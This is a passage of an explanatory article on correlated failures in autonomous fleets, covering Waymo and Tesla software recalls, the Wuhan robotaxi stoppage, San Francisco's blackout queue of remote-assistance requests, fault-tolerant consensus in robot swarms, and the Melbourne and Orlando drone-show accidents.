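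A recall has some force, even though it can look like paperwork. Waymo describes its recalls as voluntary, but it filed the recall over the towed truck only after five discussions with NHTSA over nearly two months. When Waymo's recall over floods included no final remedy, NHTSA required the company to submit an amended report describing one. NHTSA can also check whether a completed recall fixed the problem. Its 2026 query into the school-bus repair can lead it to demand a new or wider recall if the repair is inadequate.

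The reports are also valuable to outsiders, since nearly everything known about how Waymo's faults arose comes from them. Using the number of recalls as a safety score would penalize this disclosure, because a company that fixed the same faults in routine updates without filing reports would score better.

These federal recalls addressed the defect in the software but left the cars on the road. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo kept driving at those times. California's DMV controls the permits for driverless operation in the state, so it could bar the cars from freeways to keep them away from the conditions that trigger the defect.

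### Two faults at Tesla and Amazon

A Tesla release from October 2021 shows how much faster people notice a fault when its trigger is common. On October 23, Tesla sent a new version of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise, to customers in an early-access programme. Some of the cars soon began giving false collision warnings and braking for no reason. Tesla withdrew the release within about a day, sent out a corrected version, and recalled 11,704 cars. By October 29, all but 17 of them had the corrected version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

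Tesla told NHTSA that two chips in the car's computer could lose contact with each other when the car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that process the camera images then ran irregularly and gave wrong speeds for nearby vehicles. The fault was in the ordinary software that ran the networks, not in the networks themselves. How quickly a fault is repaired depends partly on how often its trigger happens to occur. Cars wake up every day, so complaints about Tesla's fault arrived within hours. The fault in Waymo's August release appeared only in a particular kind of encounter with a school bus, and Waymo's engineers did not find the cause until October.

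On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during test flights in light rain at Pendleton, Oregon. The rain caused false readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. As a result, the software registered the drones as landed and cut power to their propellers while they were still high in the air. The federal investigation linked the crashes to a software change that had made the lidar more sensitive to rain. Nobody was hurt, but Amazon paused its drone deliveries for about two months while it changed the software.

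As with the school buses, a change to one part of the system made an unchanged part unsafe. Cutting the power after landing is reasonable as long as the software correctly detects the landing. The MK30 lacked the underside switches that confirmed ground contact on Amazon's previous model, although Amazon disputed that removing them caused the crashes. Nothing in the public account indicates that a learned model was involved.

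### Waymo's defence

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, replacing the fleet with human drivers because of these recalls would lead to more injuries. Human drivers also pass school buses. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles, including one following the Waymo, passed the same bus while it was stopped.

However, a comparison of crash rates reflects a fault only after it has caused crashes. The school-bus and closed-lane incidents caused none, so they hardly affect the 95%, although a car could have hit a child or a road worker. For these faults, the relevant comparison would be how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus or enter a closed lane, per bus or closure encountered.

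Waymo also points out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses. The mistake about when to go therefore did not disable the protection against hitting someone, but it left that protection as the only one. In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

The company's claim of rapid repair is well supported for the flood limits, which it imposed the same day, and reasonably well supported for the school-bus update, which reached every car within 18 days of the decision to send it. The freeway repairs were also quick, but incidents continued after each one. A fleet operator can update thousands of cars in two weeks and still need months to learn whether the update works, because the cars have to encounter the conditions that triggered the problem again.

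A shared fault becomes a more pressing problem as the fleet grows. A fault in every Waymo car would have affected 444 cars at the end of 2023 and would affect 4,488 today, and the company reportedly plans to reach 20,000. With 20,000 cars, the eight closed-lane incidents of October and early November would become about 36 if freeway driving grew in proportion and the cars had the same fault.

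## When every machine needs the same servers or human helpers

A shared service can stop a fleet by failing or by falling behind. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic one evening in March 2026, and the leading explanation is that they lost contact with the operator's servers. In San Francisco three months earlier, a power cut led so many Waymos to request help that the people answering could not keep up.

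### What a machine needs from outside

Some machines depend on a connection more than others. A warehouse robot that needs a central planner's permission for each stretch of aisle will stop within seconds if the planner stops responding. A driverless taxi makes its driving decisions on board, so it could in principle finish a trip without a connection. The table gives typical behaviour, though companies' designs differ.

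| What the machine needs | If the reply is slow | If the connection is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Map updates | It drives on an older map | The stored map works until a road changes |
| Dispatch | Passengers wait longer | It finishes its trip but gets no new one |
| Permission to proceed | It waits where it is | It stays there, or decides alone after a time limit |
| Remote assistance | It waits, perhaps in a traffic lane | It has to solve the problem alone or stop |

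Waymo's remote assistants give advice, which the car can reject. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time that month for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which works out to about one for every 43 cars. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned US operators and found significant differences in how quickly their assistants respond.

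A machine can't immediately distinguish a slow reply from a lost connection, so designers usually limit how long it waits. If the limit is 5 seconds, a 6-second network dropout stops every machine on that network. A one-minute limit lets the machines keep running through the dropout, but a car at 60 km/h then travels a kilometre before it reacts to a lost connection.

If a car uses its connection mainly to get help, the designer can instead let it keep driving after the connection drops until it needs help. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help about once every five hours. A 15-minute outage would stop all 1,000 if they were designed to stop when the connection drops, but only about 50 if they kept driving until they needed help. The drawback is that nobody can supervise the other 950 or order them to stop during the outage.

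### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

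A traffic police officer put the number of affected robotaxis at 100 or more, and local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)). Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes the trip of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took almost two hours.

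Another passenger's car displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and got out. FintecDaily金融科技日报 published this account in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's later return.

### Competing explanations and no published cause

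The police finding of a "system failure" was preliminary and could mean a crashed server, a broken network link or a bug in the cars.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the fault was more likely in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems than in the driving software. An unnamed industry insider thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check, and that the cars had stopped as a protective measure. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the stoppage, combines the two explanations and presents them as fact without naming a source. It says that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered their minimal-risk response, and they stopped where they were.

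These explanations are compatible, since a lost connection could have triggered a protective stop. The messages passengers received about a network problem also fit. Passengers could still phone the police, so the city's mobile networks evidently hadn't all failed, and the fault was more likely in Baidu's servers or the cars' own link to them. But none of this explains why the connection would have failed, and a faulty software release or a date-related bug could also have stopped many cars on the same evening.

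Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded. It could still drive then, so its long wait in a traffic lane is harder to excuse. Zhu said cars in this situation should ideally pull over to the roadside.

By September 2026, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily金融科技日报. No public information indicates that a learned model was at fault. Without a published cause, other operators can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

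### China's permit freeze and new rules

China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April 2026 after an outage at Baidu. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. Regulators also told local governments to review their own safety monitoring. Baidu's outage therefore stopped its competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding too, though their existing services kept running.

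The review ended in late June, and by July some cities had begun to issue permits again (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*). One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's service in Wuhan took longer to recover. Users could book rides again in August, but only in outlying districts, and in one of them they waited a long time without getting a car.

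China has also written rules that address this problem. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft national standard completed in June required a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The final standard, GB 44721-2026, came out on July 30 and takes effect on July 1, 2027. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, said in an interview in 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself without relying on a person inside, must be able to move to a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic. A car that stopped in the fast lane of an elevated road would not meet that goal.

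OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) also credits the outage with prompting a draft road safety law with special provisions for driverless vehicles. This probably overstates the outage's influence, because China's police ministry published a proposed revision of the law in 2021. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the rules, lists both versions.

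Shanghai's new rules for driverless trials, in force since October 30, require the operator to send someone to a stranded car within 15 minutes. The city's earlier draft, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, allowed two hours. The shorter limit is reasonable for one car with a flat tyre, but an operator with 100 stranded cars would need about 100 people ready to leave at once.

### San Francisco's blackout

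On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across a wide area. Fortune reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped at the dark lights with hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections. One resident counted five at the crossing outside his apartment.

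Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

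The company didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the 7,000 crossings are hard to interpret. If one car got stuck for every 100 crossings, that would have meant about 70 blockages, enough to cause serious trouble on streets that were already jammed.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

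Waymo paused the service that evening. It told the cars to pull over and park, brought them back to its depots in waves, and resumed rides on Sunday afternoon.

Afterward, Waymo began sending its cars more information about power cuts in their area, so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. The same checks, manageable for a small fleet, had become a bottleneck as the fleet grew.

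### A thousand cars and ten helpers

Such a bottleneck forms quickly. Suppose the imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars has ten helpers, and each can handle 30 requests an hour. Together they can answer 300 requests an hour, and the cars normally make about 200. If the requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 6 seconds, and roughly five cars in six get a helper immediately. Each helper is idle a third of the time, so a manager might think ten were too many.

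Now suppose a blackout makes all 1,000 cars ask for help within a few minutes. The wait depends on a car's place in the queue:

wait in hours ≈ place in the queue / (number of helpers × requests each handles per hour)

The last car waits 1,000 / (10 × 30) hours, or about 3 hours 20 minutes. The average car waits about 1 hour 40 minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as on a normal day.

As with recovery crews, staffing for average demand works only if the cars' problems are independent. If they are, the number of requests in an hour typically varies by about 14 either side of 200, and an hour with 300 practically never happens. But a blackout triggers all 1,000 requests at once.

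The queue may also fail to shrink, because a car that gets permission to cross one dark intersection soon arrives at another. If every car had to ask at every crossing, 300 answers an hour for 1,000 cars would let each car advance about one intersection every 3 hours 20 minutes. A car ten intersections from its depot would need more than a day to reach it. Delays in San Francisco were not nearly as bad, since Waymo's cars asked at only some of the signals.

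A larger pool of helpers shared by several cities can clear a surge of requests from one city faster. At the same hypothetical rate, seventy people would clear 1,000 requests in about 29 minutes if the other cities sent none.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The table applies four remedies, one at a time, to the same blackout.

| Remedy | Assumption | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 requests, ten helpers | 3 hours 20 minutes |
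| More local authority | Cars settle 90% of cases alone | 20 minutes |
| Priority rules | The 50 most obstructive cars go first | 10 minutes for those 50, 3 hours 20 minutes for the last car |
| Spare staff | 200 helpers | 10 minutes |
| Limit on cars in the area | 200 cars instead of 1,000 | 40 minutes |

Giving the cars more authority is inexpensive and works well, and Waymo chose this remedy. It is also the only one in the table that helps when the connection is lost, because the cars then can't reach any helpers. The risk is that removing a check that seems unnecessary may sometimes allow a crash. If removing it led to one more dangerous crossing per 1,000 dark signals, there would be seven more across 7,000 signals. But people also make mistakes. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus.

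A company can also have a helper give one answer for all the cars at an intersection. If the 1,000 cars were waiting in groups of ten, 100 answers would free them all in 20 minutes, but a wrong answer would affect ten cars rather than one. Sending every car the same information about a power cut carries a similar risk if the information is wrong.

Priority rules don't reduce the total work, but they add little delay. Putting the 50 most obstructive cars first delays each of the others by at most 10 minutes. It is hard to know which cars those are, though. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so helpers might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the software treats each car as a separate case.

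Spare staff are expensive, and on an ordinary day the requests would keep only about 7 of the 200 helpers busy. Shanghai's rules for trials effectively require this kind of reserve, with one remote safety officer per car by default and never fewer than one for every three. At that minimum, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have 334 officers, who could clear the blackout's requests in about 6 minutes. Unlike Waymo's assistants, they must also be able to take control of a car in an emergency. That ratio makes sense for a trial, but paying so many officers would use up much of what a company saves by not having drivers.

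Limiting the number of cars in an area shortens the queue and leaves fewer cars in the way. A permanent limit makes passengers wait longer every day, so a temporary one is more attractive, especially if the operator stops sending cars into the area at the first sign of trouble, as Koopman suggested.

The remedies also work well together. If 200 cars were in the area and handled 90% of cases on board, ten helpers would get only 20 requests, and the last car would wait 4 minutes.

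Rules California adopted in 2026 let public officials impose some of these limits. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The state can also restrict a fleet's size and where it drives. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

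The company must send the instruction within two minutes, but the cars may take longer to leave. A car can't obey the instruction if it has lost its connection or if other stopped cars have boxed it in. Officials would therefore need to act before the queue forms, while most of the cars can still move.

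## How errors spread between robots in a swarm

Robots that coordinate directly with one another don't need a central server, but they have to rely on their neighbours' reports and movements. One robot's error can therefore spread even when all the others work as designed.

### Agreeing by averaging

Suppose the robots in a swarm have to agree on the position of a charging station. Each robot starts with its own measurement. In every round, it replaces its value with a weighted average of that value and the ones its neighbours send:

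new value of robot i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × current value of robot j, where Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much robot i relies on robot j, and it is zero if i can't receive messages from j. Engineers call this method linear consensus. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), the robots' values converge on a weighted average of their starting values if two-way links connect the whole swarm, directly or through other robots.

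If 100 robots have independent errors of about 10 cm and equal influence on the result, the agreed position is typically off by 10/√100 = 1 cm. If the manufacturer has also loaded the same wrong camera setting onto every robot, adding a 10 cm error in one direction, averaging does not reduce this systematic error.

Averaging reduces error less when some robots have more influence than others. If one robot has half the total influence, perhaps because it is the only link between two groups, the typical error is about 5 cm rather than 1 cm.

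Averaging headings takes care, because the ordinary average of 359° and 1°, which are both almost due north, is 180°, or due south. A programmer who forgot this would put the same mistake in every robot, and it might go unnoticed until the swarm travelled north.

### One robot that never updates

Suppose 99 robots have the correct position, one is wrong by 10 m, and they all receive one another's estimates. If the faulty robot averages the estimates as the others do, the swarm settles only 10 cm from the correct position.

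If the faulty robot's receiver is broken, it keeps sending the same wrong value and never updates. The others then move 1% of the remaining distance toward that value in every round:

error after k rounds = 10 m × (1 − 0.99ᵏ)

After 100 rounds the other robots are off by 6.3 m, and after 459 rounds, or about 46 seconds at ten rounds a second, they are within 10 cm of the faulty robot's value. A swarm of 1,000 would take nearly eight minutes to converge on the same value. By then the faulty robot would no longer stand out, because all the others would have nearly the same value.

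Robots can limit the damage by continuing to measure. If each working robot gives 10% of the weight to a fresh, accurate measurement in every round, the swarm settles about 83 cm from the truth instead of 10 m. But fresh measurements don't correct errors caused by a wrong camera setting.

### A line of followers

Errors can also spread through movement. When robots travel in a line and one brakes, the robot behind it has to brake too, and may brake harder. If each robot's spacing error is 10% larger than that of the robot ahead, a 10 cm error grows to 67 cm after 20 robots. If each error is 10% smaller instead, the 10 cm error shrinks to about 1.2 cm.

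A line is string stable if spacing errors don't grow as they pass along it. A robot may smooth out slow changes but exaggerate faster ones, so the condition has to hold at every frequency ω:

|G(ω)| = size of a robot's spacing error / size of the error of the robot ahead ≤ 1

The errors shrink at any frequency where the ratio is below 1. In a simple model, each robot aims to stay h seconds behind the one ahead and takes about τ seconds to adjust its speed. The ratio is then:

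|G(ω)|² = 1 / [(1 − hτω²)² + h²ω²]

Wobbles of every frequency pass from robot to robot without growing only if the time gap between robots, h, is at least twice their response time, τ. A robot that takes 0.5 seconds to respond therefore needs a gap of at least 1 second. With a gap of 0.5 seconds, a wobble that repeats every 4.4 seconds grows by about 15% from one robot to the next and is nearly 18 times as large after 20 robots.

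The fault in that line is the gap setting all the robots share, not a broken robot. It would be easy to miss in a small test, because the wobble grows by only a third with a leader and two followers. Sending the leader's speed to every robot by radio can also keep errors from growing, but then the whole line depends on the radio and on the leader's speed reading.

### Why a half-failed robot can be worse than a dead one

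*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) analyses how faults in individual robots would affect a swarm that has to find and surround a beacon, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Each robot regularly broadcasts its presence and a list of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour that few of its other neighbours can still hear, it assumes it is leaving the swarm and turns back.

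When a robot loses all power, it stops broadcasting, and the others steer around it and move on. If only its motors fail, it keeps broadcasting, so its neighbours keep turning back to stay with it, which can hold the swarm in place.

Winfield and Nembrini considered six kinds of failure and five group behaviours, such as staying together and moving toward the beacon. They assumed that fewer than 5% of the robots had failed. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm and nine had only minor effects. The other six were serious, and all involved a robot that couldn't travel but still seemed to belong to the group. Total failure of a robot was the least harmful of the six kinds of failure.

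Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-puck robots that moved as a group toward an infrared beacon. No single robot could sense the beacon's direction, and the group needed at least five robots to move toward it. The researchers made one or two robots fail and timed how long the rest took to get away from the failed ones, with ten runs for each kind of failure.

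| Failed robots | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One with failed motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two with failed motors only | 1,279 seconds, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

The times varied so much between runs that the extra minute for one dead robot could be chance. One robot with failed motors had a much clearer effect, more than doubling the time. Its infrared lights kept flashing, so the others were still drawn to it. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs, and in the other six, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind.

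### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Adding spare robots might seem to make a swarm safer, but Bjerknes and Winfield found that it could do the opposite. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go before its last member is clear of a failed robot. In their model, the time to get away is proportional to the number of robots, N:

time to get away ≈ 87.9 seconds × N

A larger swarm also has more failures per hour, so the number of new failures while the swarm is getting away grows roughly with the square of its size. The number of failures it can tolerate, set at 10% of the robots, grows only in proportion to its size. The table shows the model's results for three swarms whose robots each run for eight hours on average before failing.

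| Robots | Time to get away | New failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |

If the robots last 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

The sizes are rough estimates, because the 10% limit comes from experiments with only ten robots and the model treats every failure as the worst kind. The argument applies only where robots need one another to do the job. If each robot can sweep its own patch of floor, one that stops leaves only its own patch unswept.

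The model assumes that robots fail independently, so a shared fault could do much more harm than it predicts. If a bug stopped the motors of five robots in a swarm of 40, the swarm would exceed its limit at once. Winfield and Nembrini described swarms as having no common-mode failure point, because there is no central command. This is reasonable for the random hardware faults they analysed, but their robots were all identical, so a mistake in the control program would be in every one. They recognised that design errors are a separate problem and much harder to analyse for a swarm as a whole.

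### Discarding extreme values

Robots can protect themselves from a stuck neighbour by ignoring the values furthest from their own. A widely studied way to do this is the W-MSR algorithm (short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designer chooses F, the number of faulty neighbours that each robot should be able to tolerate. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) sets out the procedure, which each robot repeats in every round:

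1. Collect the neighbours' values.
2. Discard the F highest values that are above the robot's own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Discard the F lowest values that are below the robot's own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. Average the remaining values with the robot's own.

Suppose F is 1, a robot's own value is 2.0 m, and its neighbours send 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 10 m. The robot discards 10 and 1.8, and its new value is the average of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3, or about 2.08 m. The average of all six values would have been 3.35 m. In the earlier swarm with one stuck robot, the other 99 would discard its value in every round and stay at the correct position.

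If the network has enough links, the working robots are certain to agree on a value between the lowest and highest of their own starting values. That value may not be their average, so the swarm loses some accuracy in exchange for protection against faulty robots.

A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group (*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024)). A network has enough links for W-MSR to work with up to F faulty neighbours per robot if it is (2F + 1)-robust. A 3-robust network can therefore tolerate one faulty neighbour per robot.

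High connectivity does not guarantee agreement under W-MSR, because the links also have to be in the right places. Suppose there are two groups of 50 robots, one with a value of 0 and the other with a value of 10. Each robot hears everyone in its own group and one robot in the other group. With F = 1, each robot discards the single value from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no robot is faulty. This network is highly connected, since splitting it in two would require removing 50 robots. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) makes this point with a similar example.

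Setting F high as a precaution can therefore leave a robot in a sparse network with no information from its neighbours, because it discards every value it receives.

### How many faulty robots a swarm can tolerate

Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different values to different neighbours. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The paper proved that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, unless their messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. Without signatures, a swarm of 100 could tolerate at most 33 Byzantine robots.

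W-MSR's guarantee is more limited, because each robot uses only the values it receives from its neighbours. If every robot receives values from every other, the (2F + 1) condition requires at least 4F + 1 robots to tolerate F Byzantine ones, so 100 robots could tolerate 24. If each faulty robot always sends the same false value to everyone, a weaker condition is enough, and 100 robots could tolerate 49 faulty ones.

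A swarm's resistance to faulty robots also depends on its network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of robots whose removal would split the network. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) reports that if the connectivity is 2F or less, F faulty robots acting together can prevent the others from agreeing on certain quantities calculated from their starting values, whatever method the others use. A line of robots has a connectivity of 1 and a ring has 2, so neither layout fully protects against even one Byzantine robot.

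### Robots that watch their neighbours

Robots can also try to find the faulty robot instead of filtering out bad values. *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, a paper from the IRIDIA robotics laboratory in Brussels, describes robots that flash their lights in step, as some fireflies do. Neighbours can then recognise a robot that doesn't flash as broken, and working robots could remove it. This is a good way to find dead robots, but a robot with failed motors might keep flashing on time, and in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments such robots did more harm than dead ones.

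In a doctoral thesis, Millard developed a method that could detect faulty robots in a swarm. Each robot simulates what its neighbours should be doing and compares the simulation with what it observes. For example, if a neighbour should be moving toward a beacon but stays still, the robot detects a fault.

The comparison depends on the simulation being right. If the simulated neighbour runs the same control program as the real one, a bug in that program will make both turn the wrong way, and the robot will find no discrepancy.

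### Tokens and votes

Another defence penalises robots that send bad information. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) showed that a swarm could use a blockchain to identify and exclude these "Byzantine" robots. A blockchain is a shared record that every robot stores and no single robot can secretly alter. It can also run small programs, called smart contracts, that apply the same rules to every robot.

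In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate what share of it is white. A robot has to deposit tokens to submit an estimate. A smart contract rewards the robot if its estimate is close to the swarm's current average and gives it nothing if the estimate is too far away. A robot that keeps sending bad estimates runs out of tokens and can no longer take part.

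*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested this method in simulations where robots could join during the task. The floor was 25% white, and the contract accepted estimates within 10 percentage points of the current average. A swarm that started with eight healthy robots still found the right answer when a new faulty robot, which always reported 0%, joined every two minutes.

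The method failed when half of the original robots were faulty, even though all the newcomers were sound. The faulty robots pulled the average so far toward 0% that the contract rejected the correct answer of 25%, which prevented the sound robots from correcting the error.

Faulty robots could also defeat the method by staying just inside the limit. They always reported 9 points below the current average, which gradually dragged the average toward zero. This takes a deliberate attacker, but sensors drifting slowly on many robots at once could have a similar effect.

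Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot lists the members it suspects, using a method the others can't see, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Newcomers must contribute a set number of valid estimates before they can vote. Requiring ten estimates rather than one reduced wrongful removals. But when the swarm began with faulty robots that disguised their reports, about a third of its members remained faulty.

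The voters first look for three or more robots whose estimates are nearly identical. Robots on different parts of a patchy floor should get different results, so very close agreement suggests something is wrong. This check could catch a bug that makes many robots report exactly the same number, but probably not a shared offset, because the estimates would still vary by the usual amount.

Judging robots by how far their estimates are from the average can also penalize a robot that is working correctly. When the white tiles were in clusters, 12 correctly working robots ended up with widely different estimates. If only one robot had seen a hole in the floor, it would also be an outlier, and the swarm might ignore its accurate report.

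### When most of the robots are wrong

All of these defences need working robots to outnumber faulty ones, either in the whole swarm or among each robot's neighbours. If all 100 robots have the same 10 cm offset, W-MSR discards a few outlying values and averages the rest to a position that is still 10 cm off, and the token contract rewards the robots for agreeing despite the error.

The failed test with half the swarm faulty is the closest of these experiments to a shared software fault. The same failure could occur if a bad software release reached half of a swarm and the operator sent in working robots to help.

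The robots in these experiments followed hand-written rules. If each robot instead ran a copy of one learned model, such as a language model, a majority could be wrong more often, because copies tend to make the same mistake when they see similar things. If the errors of any two robots have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

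When the correlation between robots' errors is r = 0.5, ten robots provide about as much information as 1.8 independent robots, and 100 provide about as much as 2. A swarm that counted them as 100 independent sources would assign far too much confidence to what they agreed on.

### Melbourne: one wind limit for 500 drones

The drones in a 2023 light show in Melbourne did not coordinate with one another, although investigators call such drones a swarm. Each followed its own pre-programmed path and had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so they stayed about 1.5 m apart only if each was in the right place at the right time.

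On July 14, 2023, the operator launched 500 of these drones over Victoria Harbour, and 427 ended up in the water. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the final report from Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB), traces the losses to wind. All the drones were the same model and had a published wind limit of 8 metres per second (29 km/h). Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second at ground level, and the pilot knew that the wind was probably stronger higher up. During the flight, the wind reached more than twice the limit.

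Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were out of position, and within the next half-minute another 78 were too. The pilot ordered the drones to hold their positions, but many could not, even at full power. Some collided, others crossed the boundary of the flying area, and the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 within 20 seconds.

The wind affected all 500 drones, and because they were identical, they reached the same physical limit at almost the same time. This could have happened without a defect in any of them. A mix of drone models with different limits might have lost fewer, although drones that stayed in formation could still have been hit by those that did not.

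The control software calculated the wind speed from how hard the drones were working, and the reading was above the limit within 10 seconds of first appearing. But the software gave no alert, and the pilot didn't know that it displayed the wind speed. A new version of the software had added the display, and the operator had no procedure for checking that pilots knew about new features.

The operator used the same wind limit to set the safety zone around the show, calculating how far a stray drone could travel if the wind stayed within 8 metres per second. The zone extended about 47 to 54 metres, but the ATSB calculated that a drone at full speed in twice the permitted wind could need more than 100 metres. The strong wind therefore made drones more likely to stray and also left the zone too small to contain them.

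The operator now flies individual drones in the show area beforehand to measure the wind. This exposes one drone to the shared trigger instead of 500.

### Orlando: a wrong centre and heading

On December 21, 2024, Sky Elements launched a 500-drone holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones began colliding soon after takeoff, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him. About 48 drones were affected, according to figures in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

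WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the final findings include two wrong settings for the whole show. Its centre was about 5 m from the intended spot, and its heading was off by about 7 degrees. The misalignment brought the flight area about 18 m closer to the spectators. A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 m from the centre by about 12 m.

The drones collided because these errors left the show out of line with the drones' places on the ground. With the wrong centre, the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several of those paths crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. If the errors had instead moved every drone's path together, the drones would have kept their spacing and could have flown a perfect-looking show too close to the crowd. Comparing their positions with one another would not have revealed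 the error.

The same wrong heading brought the geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain stray drones, too close to the audience. The geofence's buffer was also 5 m instead of 1 m, because Sky Elements had changed its standard 12 days earlier and the pilot had not updated the laptop.

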